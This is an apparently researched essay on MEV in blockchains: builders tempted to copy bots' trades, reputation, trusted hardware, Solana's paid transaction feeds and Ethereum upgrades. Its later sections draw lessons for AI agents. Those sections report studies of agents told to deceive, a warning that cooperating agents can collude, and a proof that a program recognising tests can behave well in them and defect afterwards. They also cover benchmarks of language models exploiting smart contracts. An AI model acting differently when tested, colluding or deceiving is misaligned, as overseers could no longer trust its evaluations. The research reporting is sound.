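Suppose an opportunity is worth $100, the builder could capture $74 of it by copying the bot's trade, and the competitive bid is $45. The safe bid is $74, which leaves the bot $26. The competitive bid leaves it $55 if the builder doesn't copy and nothing if it does, so the bot should bid safely if it expects the builder to copy more than 53 per cent of the time. This payment for protection resembles a bribe, which the builder receives because it can copy, whether or not it ever does.

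Adadurov and colleagues look for such payments in the 2.2 million transactions they had used to compare auction formats. Bots that traded on price differences paid about 45 per cent of the value of small opportunities. The share rose for larger opportunities, then levelled off at 74 per cent. They interpret this upper level as the safe bid, which gives them an estimate of γ. They use that estimate to calculate how much more builders could have earned by copying every trade for which the bid was too low.

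| Type of trade | Estimated share a builder could copy | What bots paid | Extra income from copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandwich | Nearly all | $57.8 million | $7.3 million |
| Arbitrage that doesn't follow another user's trade | 74% | $18.3 million | $24.3 million |
| Trade placed just after another user's | 70% | $18.3 million | $5.5 million |
| Liquidation | 88% | $7.0 million | $12.4 million |

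The total is $49.4 million, nearly half of what the bots paid. Sandwiches are the easiest trades to copy, but bots already pay out nearly all of their value, so a builder could take little more by copying them.

These figures estimate how tempted builders are to copy trades, but Adadurov and colleagues did not observe any builder doing so. Their estimate of γ is also uncertain because payments could level off for other reasons, such as having only a few serious competitors for the largest opportunities. The liquidation result is another reason for caution, because the paper's model assumes that complex liquidations are hard to copy as they need private equipment, yet the estimated share is 88 per cent. That figure comes from a small, noisy sample, but it may also mean that the method partly measures competition.

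A builder that thought only about today's block would copy whenever it paid. A builder that wants to stay in business also has to consider its reputation. Let π be its honest monthly income from bots, Δ what it could gain by copying, p the chance that bots notice and leave, and δ the value today of a dollar earned next month. Honesty pays if

Δ ≤ p × δ / (1 − δ) × π.

The right-hand side is the future income the builder can expect to lose. For beaverbuild, one of the largest builders, π is $3.74 million and Δ is $10.10 million. If bots have a 10 per cent chance of noticing, beaverbuild should stay honest as long as it values a dollar a year from now at 65 cents or more, as most companies would. If the chance is only 1 per cent, it would have to value that dollar at 96 cents or more, and fewer companies would. Adadurov and colleagues expect p, the chance of noticing, to be low because a bot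 can't tell a copied trade from a lost auction.

This comparison makes reputation look weaker than it is, because it counts what beaverbuild could have gained over the whole year of data, $10.10 million, as the gain from a single month's cheating. Spreading that gain evenly over twelve months lowers the 96 cents to about 59. Reputation might therefore keep a large builder honest even if bots rarely notice cheating, though it offers much less assurance about a builder that expects to close soon.

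### Hardware that hides the trades

BuilderNet, a system for building blocks jointly, runs inside *trusted execution environments*, protected areas of a processor whose contents even the machine's operator can't read. The operator can't copy a bundle because it never sees one in usable form. This protection is closer to a commitment than a good reputation is, because it removes the option to cheat. Bot owners still have to trust the hardware maker and whoever checks that the right program is running.

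Adadurov and colleagues find that bots paid BuilderNet only 12.3 per cent of their trades' value, a smaller share than they paid any other major builder. They also calculate that an operator able to copy those trades could have gained $23 million, nearly half of the total for all builders. They think bots send BuilderNet their most easily copied trades because it can't copy them, and that bots don't pay extra for that safety.

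That is plausible, but the two figures aren't independent evidence. The possible gain is the copyable value minus the bid, so low bids make it larger. Bids could also be low because fewer bots compete for the trades that go to BuilderNet. A better test would be whether the same bot bids less for similar trades there than elsewhere.

### Early access for sale on Solana

On Solana, which has no public mempool, the validator due to produce the next block receives most transactions directly. In principle only that validator sees a trade before it runs, but the many sandwich trades on Solana suggest that some bots also see trades early.

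In September 2026 Andrei Vacariu of Corvus Labs published an explanation, reported in *Quants are paying $4,000 a month to front-run Solana trades* (Wise, 2026). Everstake, which runs one of Solana's larger validators, sells a feed of pending trades for $4,000 a month. Vacariu alleges that it also pays other validators at least 10 SOL (about $1,000) a month to copy their incoming transactions to its servers. He traced payments on the blockchain to several companies, including more than 950 SOL since July to one called Staking Facilities.

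Everstake replied that it uses filters to prevent front-running and sandwiching, and that it does not encourage either. The payments Vacariu traced support the claim that validators earn money by sharing access, but they don't show how often buyers use the feed to trade ahead of users. Measuring that would require matching particular trades to particular customers.

Reputation is a poor safeguard here because users don't choose the validator. Vacariu points out that they "can't tell which leaders mirror their traffic, and can't opt out". On Ethereum, a bot operator who suspects a builder can at least stop sending it bundles. On Solana, a trader would first have to find out which validators share their traffic, then know the schedule and wait for another validator's turn.

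### Giving users a share

Some systems keep the people who order transactions but return part of the profit to users. Flashbots' MEV-Share lets a user reveal selected details of a pending trade to bots that want to trade just after it. According to EconoTimes' *Ethereum's Block Ordering Can Reward Searchers and Cut Swap Output*, the user receives 90 per cent of the eligible profit by default. If a user's large purchase leaves a pool's price out of line with prices elsewhere and creates $20 of eligible profit, the user gets $18.

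The default guarantees users a share of any proceeds, so a trade that no bot wants earns them nothing. It also doesn't bind the builder, who has to keep the hidden details private and not trade ahead of the user. A rebate makes honest handling more attractive to users and can give a bot a reason to trade only after them instead of sandwiching them, but it doesn't stop a builder that has decided to cheat.

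### Promises backed by deposits

A deposit works better if outsiders can prove that somebody broke a promise. When a validator signs two blocks for the same turn, the two signatures are the proof, and the network can take the penalty without asking anyone to judge. The penalty also has to be large enough. Roughly, a deposit D discourages cheating if p × D is greater than the gain, where p is the chance of proving it. In the brothers' attack, a one-ether penalty could not have protected trades worth $20 million, even if proof had been certain.

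Designers can extend the idea by having validators promise in advance to include a particular transaction. This promise is called a *preconfirmation*. The validator signs it and forfeits a deposit if the finished block lacks the transaction. Anyone can compare the promise with the block, so a contract could check whether the validator kept it. A user with such a promise can act on it before the block appears, as Bob could act on Ann's visible commitment in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

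Comparing a block with the signed promises about it cannot reveal whether a validator or builder read a trade and passed it to a friend to copy, because the block may still satisfy every promise. If a builder could gain $100,000 by copying and had a 1 per cent chance of being found out, the deposit would have to be at least $10 million to deter it. Someone would also have to judge whether copying had taken place, because the only evidence would be two similar trades. Deposits are therefore suited to promises about what a block will contain, while promises not to use information need something like BuilderNet's hardware, or encryption that hides the contents of transactions until their order is fixed.

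### Writing the exchange into Ethereum's rules

Ethereum's developers plan to make relays unnecessary. Their next upgrade, Glamsterdam, will build the exchange between builders and validators into the network's own rules. Everstake describes this as replacing relays with "in-protocol bids, commitments, and payments". A builder will sign an offer that identifies its block and the price, and the validator will choose one. The network will normally collect the price from the builder even if the builder fails to deliver the block. The validator therefore won't need a relay to guarantee its payment, and the builder won't have to show its block to a third party before the validator commits to it.

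This is not yet in use on the main network. The Ethereum Foundation's *Checkpoint #9* (2026) reported in April that the new exchange was proving harder to build than expected. In August the Ethereum Foundation (2026) opened a temporary test network to the public, and on 6 October the upgrade went live on Sepolia, a longer-lived test network. The foundation then postponed the next test, on a network called Hoodi, four days before the planned start (*Protocol Announcements*).

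Glamsterdam also changes what some operations cost in gas, and developers delayed it to find out how this would affect contracts already in use, not because of relays. Even code that nobody can edit can behave differently if the network changes the price of running it. Chowdhary (2026), in *Ethereum Sets Glamsterdam Hoodi Activation for Dec. 15*, reports that security reviews found roughly 200 issues, none critical, and that the developers decided on 26 November to go ahead without changes. At the start of December they had not set a date for the main network, so validators there still depended on relays.

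Under the new rules, bots will still have to trust builders with their bundles, because builders will read them before making an offer. A validator will still be able to sign a second block after the builder reveals the first. After the 2023 attack, Flashbots asked researchers to check whether a built-in exchange could have similar weaknesses.

For Hegotá, the upgrade after Glamsterdam, developers have chosen a feature called FOCIL. It lets several validators list pending transactions that the next block has to include, which makes it much harder for a single builder to exclude someone's transactions. The lists consist of transactions that are already public, so a trader who wants this protection has to return to the public mempool, where sandwich bots can target the trade.

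## How far the record carries over to AI agents

The bots described so far are fairly simple programs. Researchers in *cooperative AI*, the study of how AI systems with different goals can work together, care about more general agents, which are built on language models and can plan, negotiate and write code. Experience with bots helps predict the behavior of such agents only where the two face similar problems.

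### The argument from blockchains

*Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) argues that cooperative AI and blockchains face similar problems. Much cooperative AI research assumes that agents can credibly commit to running certain code and let others simulate it, or that a trusted mediator coordinates them. Blockchains have put versions of these assumptions into practice with billions of dollars at stake.

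The mediator is the main weakness. Simulation helps agents cooperate in theory, but on Ethereum, whoever orders the transactions can simulate all the users, and the users can't simulate that party in return. That party can use the advantage to take their money. Sun and colleagues point out that an auctioneer can exploit bidders in the same way. Suppose the two highest bids are $100 and $60, and the winner pays the second-highest bid. An auctioneer who sees the bids can add a fake one of $99 and collect $39 more.

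They also expect agents to compete to commit first, because the first to commit can demand nearly all the gains from cooperation. In earlier experiments they cite, agents learned to propose contracts that left the other side almost nothing. An agent might flood the network so that the mediator never receives its rivals' commitments.

Proving which program an agent runs is also difficult. Companies may not want to reveal how their agents work, so they might ask a mediator to vouch for them, but the mediator could take bribes to lie. Cryptography can prove that a particular model produced an output, but in 2023 this added 10 to 20 times the normal running time, even for a small model such as GPT-2. Watching for cheating and punishing it takes less computation, but this fails when cheating once can bring in far more than the penalty, as it did for the Peraire-Bueno brothers.

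All six authors worked for Flashbots, the investment firm Pantera Capital or the Ethereum Foundation, so they had an interest in drawing AI researchers to blockchains. They also offer analogies, not experiments. The later sBOLD theft supports their warning about mediators, since about half the money seems to have gone to validators. Their prediction about committing first has less support. Bots pay heavily for an early place in the block, which is not the same as committing first, and no Stackelberg attack on a live blockchain is known.

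### Agents that can negotiate

Bots mostly compete for fixed prizes. If one takes an arbitrage opportunity, the others can't, so they would have little reason to cooperate even if they could read each other's code perfectly. AI agents will also do work that can benefit both sides, such as negotiating a supply contract. The rarity of cooperation among bots is therefore weak evidence that AI agents won't cooperate.

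General ability doesn't produce cooperation by itself, though. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models in the Prisoner's Dilemma and three similar games, and told each model to maximize its own points. It then added arrangements that make cooperation worthwhile in theory. In the table, 0 per cent is the payoff when everyone defects and 100 per cent is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column shows results for a simulated population whose users keep switching to the models that do best.

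| Arrangement | Average payoff | After users switch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 59% | 99% |
| Changing partners, with each partner's recent history | 32% | – |
| Changing partners, with a fuller history | 23% | – |
| A mediator that can act for the players | 70% | 100% |
| A contract with payments between players | 80% | 100% |

For the last two arrangements, each model proposed a mediator or a contract, and the models voted on which proposal to use. In the Prisoner's Dilemma at the payoffs used earlier, for example, the players could agree that anyone who defects against a cooperator pays the cooperator $2. Defecting against a cooperator would earn $2 instead of $4, and cooperating with a defector would earn $2 instead of nothing. Under this contract, each player does better by cooperating, whatever the other does.

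An ordinary bot can't invent such a contract or discuss it with a rival, so the ability to negotiate makes cooperation more likely among AI agents than among bots. But the experiment guaranteed that the mediator was honest and that every payment was made, and Sun and colleagues question both assumptions. A smart contract could guarantee the payments only if it could detect who had defected, which is often hard, as it is with solvers' prices.

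The models also divided the gains unevenly. With contracts, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 114 per cent of the payoff from full cooperation, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 56 per cent. Claude's results varied widely between games, however. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice". They also warn that agents good at cooperating can collude against everyone else.

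### Operators and disposable identities

The operator of an AI agent can change its instructions or replace the underlying model overnight, just as a bot's owner can rewrite its private program. The experience with bots carries over directly in this respect, so an agent's promise is more credible if it is written into a contract that holds a deposit than if it depends on the agent's character.

Identities on a blockchain are disposable too, because anyone can create a new address for almost nothing. Sun and colleagues think software agents are more prone than people to *Sybil attacks*, in which one party pretends to be many. That would make it hard for AI agents to build useful reputations.

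The *CoopEval* results suggest that reputation might work badly even when identities are reliable. When partners changed every round, the models cooperated less with a partner who had cooperated in the previous round than with one who had no history. Giving the models more history made the average result worse. The models could not take new names to escape a bad record, and being able to do so would presumably have weakened reputation further.

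Many AI agents will act for a company or person whom others can find and sue. Their promises should therefore be more credible than an anonymous bot's, especially if the operators have agreed in writing to what their agents will do. Without such terms, as in the Peraire-Bueno case, knowing who the operators are may not be enough to make the agents' promises credible.

### When an agent can see only part of another

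A contract's bytecode determines how it will respond in every situation, and a patient reader can often work out those responses. A neural network's *weights*, the numbers that turn its input into output, also describe it completely. But a large model can have billions of weights, and nobody can reliably work out from them how it will act in every situation. Anyone who has the weights can test the model, but tests cover only some of the situations it might meet. Publishing an AI agent's weights therefore reveals less than publishing a simple contract's code.

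Duclaux and colleagues studied this kind of partial transparency with eight simple programs that play the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two cooperators earn 2 points each and two defectors earn nothing. A player who defects against a cooperator earns 3, and the cooperator loses 1. Each program receives probabilities for which of the eight it is facing, instead of the opponent's code.

The experiment varies two quantities. *Transparency*, t, is the share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that these clues remove, from 0 (the clues reveal nothing) to 1 (they identify the opponent exactly). *Caution*, α, is how sure a program must be before it cooperates. It cooperates if

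probability of facing a program it would cooperate with ≥ α.

With α at 0.8, a program that is 75 per cent sure defects, and one that is 85 per cent sure cooperates.

Cooperation appeared suddenly as transparency rose. With caution at 0.8, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47, but at 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium existed, and every simulated population reached it. With caution at 0.5, a transparency of 0.14 was enough. Programs that required certainty cooperated fully only when they could identify their opponent exactly.

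These thresholds apply when the clues are about how the opponent behaves towards other programs. When the clues came from similarities in the code, the threshold at a caution of 0.5 was only 0.07. In a few narrow ranges of low transparency, populations cycled without settling. Some of the outcomes depend on an unsolved problem in logic about how long certain proofs must be. When Duclaux and colleagues repeated the analysis with the opposite assumption about that problem, high transparency still led to full cooperation, but there was no longer a single threshold.

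They also prove a result that matters more for neural networks. If each player can make its program do anything in the actual game without changing what the other player observes, the stable outcomes are the same as if the players could observe nothing, so in the Prisoner's Dilemma both defect. Testing has this weakness if a program can recognize the tests, because it can behave well in them and defect afterwards. The counterfeit tokens used to rob jaredfromsubway.eth worked in much the same way.

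Opaque weights therefore make cooperation harder for AI agents than for programs with readable code. The experiment's thresholds are unlikely to carry over to AI agents, because every program in it knew the complete list of eight possible opponents, whereas an AI agent could meet a model it has never encountered. Duclaux and colleagues acknowledge a large gap between their "toy programs" and language models.

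### Language models as readers and writers of programs

An AI agent's weights are hard to understand, but the agent can write a short program and commit to that instead. Other agents then need to understand only the program. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested how well language models read and write such programs.

For the reading test, the researchers collected 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The models had to predict whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time when the researchers had removed the comments and disguised the strategies' names, and still 84 per cent of the time after they replaced every name in the code with a random string. Models were less accurate on programs that made random choices.

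Programs used to be much worse at reading each other. Glass (2026) reports in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* that the top three entrants in a 2013 tournament ignored their opponents' code and played at random. But even 88 per cent accuracy on a fixed collection of programs offers less protection than it seems to, because a hostile player who knows which model will read its code can look for a program that the model misjudges, as the people who set traps for bots did.

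In the writing test, paired agents, all based on the model Kimi K2, each wrote a new program for each of ten rounds after seeing their opponent's previous one. Some had instructions only to maximize their payoff, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it helped. The deceptive agents did not do substantially better than their opponents. In simulated evolution on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the population could settle on either the honest agents or the deceptive ones. When the game was instead one where players move around a grid and can take each other's coins, the agents instructed only to maximize their payoff displaced both.

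The programs examined their opponents' code most in the first round and much less afterwards. Instead, the models studied the opponent's old program between rounds and wrote a new one in response. Bot owners similarly study rivals at leisure and then deploy a fast program. A program that its author can replace after each round commits the author for that round only, so these agents were closer to playing an ordinary repeated game than to making a lasting commitment.

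Strategies don't have to be written in code. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses language models as approximate interpreters of other agents' policies. Glass goes further and has players write their strategies in plain English. One player reads the other's strategy and either splits a sum of 60 equally or keeps it all. Claude Opus 4.6 decided what each strategy implied in each pairing.

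The best of the nine strategies shared only with players who would share with it. Always sharing came eighth, and always taking everything came last. Two other models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, matched 98 and 96 per cent of the 81 decisions. A change of wording therefore needn't break cooperation, as a stray space does with CliqueBot. However, the scoring meant that players lost little by sharing, because receiving one share raised a player's score about as much as giving five lowered it.

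When two copies of the winning strategy met, their rule allowed both to share or both to take. Claude, the judge, chose sharing, and Glass acknowledges that this outcome came from the judge rather than the strategies. The players also had to accept the same judge, so the design brings back the trusted mediator that Sun and colleagues warn about.

### AI systems that read contracts

Language models can already find faults in real contracts and write the transactions that exploit them. In 2025 Xiao, Killian and colleagues, working in research programmes run by Anthropic and MATS, built SCONE-bench, a test made from 405 contracts that thieves had robbed. A model has to find the fault in each contract and carry out the theft on a private copy of the blockchain. Between them, ten models succeeded on 207 of the contracts.

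Some models' training data might have included accounts of the older thefts. The models together succeeded on 19 of the 34 thefts that took place after the training data ended, taking a simulated $4.6 million. Two contracts accounted for 92 per cent of the money, so the number of successes is a more stable measure of ability than the dollar total.

Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, ran an updated version of the test in May 2026 on 12 thefts reported since the start of the year. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on all 12 and took a simulated $35 million, about $15 million more than the next best model. The takings of Anthropic's models had doubled about every three weeks since Claude Opus 4.5.

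EVMbench, by OpenAI and Paradigm, separately tests how well AI agents find, fix and exploit faults in smart contracts, using about 120 serious faults from 40 earlier audits. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) reports that GPT-5.3-Codex scored 71.0 per cent at exploiting faults, compared with 33.3 per cent for GPT-5, released about six months earlier. Finding and fixing faults were harder, with best scores at launch of 45.6 per cent and 41.5 per cent respectively, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities*. OpenAI observed that models sometimes stopped looking after finding one fault.

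Some of the test material was faulty. OpenZeppelin (2026) reviewed it and found at least four supposedly severe faults that nobody could exploit. Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, also suspected that models had seen many of the audits in training, and tested them on 22 thefts that took place after the models' release. The best model found 65 per cent of the faults, but none of 110 attempts ended in a profitable theft.

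Two months later, Mythos Preview scored 12 out of 12, so this failure was not a lasting limit. The newer model is probably only part of the reason, because SCONE-bench is also easier in some ways. Models get eight attempts at each contract, and in the original version they received the contract's balances and a tool for finding trading routes. Peng and colleagues made the models gather the necessary information and prepare the tokens themselves.

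### What cheaper reading does to each side

Xiao and colleagues also had models search 2,849 recently published contracts with no known faults. GPT-5 found two that it could exploit, for a simulated gain of $3,694. The search cost $3,476, or $1.22 per contract. If c is the cost of searching one contract, q the chance that the search produces a working theft, and R the average amount taken, searching is profitable when

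q × R > c.

Here q was 2 in 2,849 and R was $1,847, so an average search brought in $1.30, eight cents more than it cost. If searching became ten times cheaper, a thief would break even at about $174 per theft instead of $1,738. Cheaper searches therefore expose small contracts that were not worth attacking before. Costs were already falling, since each new generation of Claude models needed about 22 per cent fewer *tokens*, the units of text that users pay for, to produce a successful theft.

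A developer can run the same search before publishing a contract, at a trivial cost compared with the money the contract will hold. But a thief needs only one fault. Suppose a contract has three faults and a search has a 45.6 per cent chance of finding each, independently of the others. A thief's search finds at least one of them 84 per cent of the time, while the developer's search finds all three only 9 per cent of the time. Repeated searches narrow the gap, unless they keep missing the same fault. Peng and colleagues recommend using AI for a first pass and human auditors for whatever depends on a contract's particular purpose. One of these researchers works for BlockSec, which sells audits, but EVMbench's results also show the value of human help. Hints from people raised one model's exploit score from 65.2 to 95.7 per cent.

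The developer's main advantage is that they can search for faults before any money is at risk. If the owner later finds a fault in code that nobody can change, they can ask users to withdraw their money, but the request may alert thieves. As reading code gets easier, it therefore becomes riskier to give up the power to repair it.

Depositors no longer need to be programmers, or to hire one, to have a contract examined, so the promises in published code could become credible to many more people. Bots could also use models to check for traps. An examination costing a few dollars might have exposed the tokens used to rob jaredfromsubway.eth. However, SCONE-bench gives a model up to an hour per contract, so a bot would have to examine tokens in advance. And the benchmarks measure how well models find faults to exploit, which may not predict how well they recognize a trap.

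Hiding code may also protect bots less in future. The 2,849 contracts in the search all had published source code, which is easier to read than bytecode. But Xiao and colleagues expect closed software to come under similar scrutiny as models get better at reverse engineering. Traders who rely on obfuscation would then need the safer permissions and stricter checks that many of them still lack.
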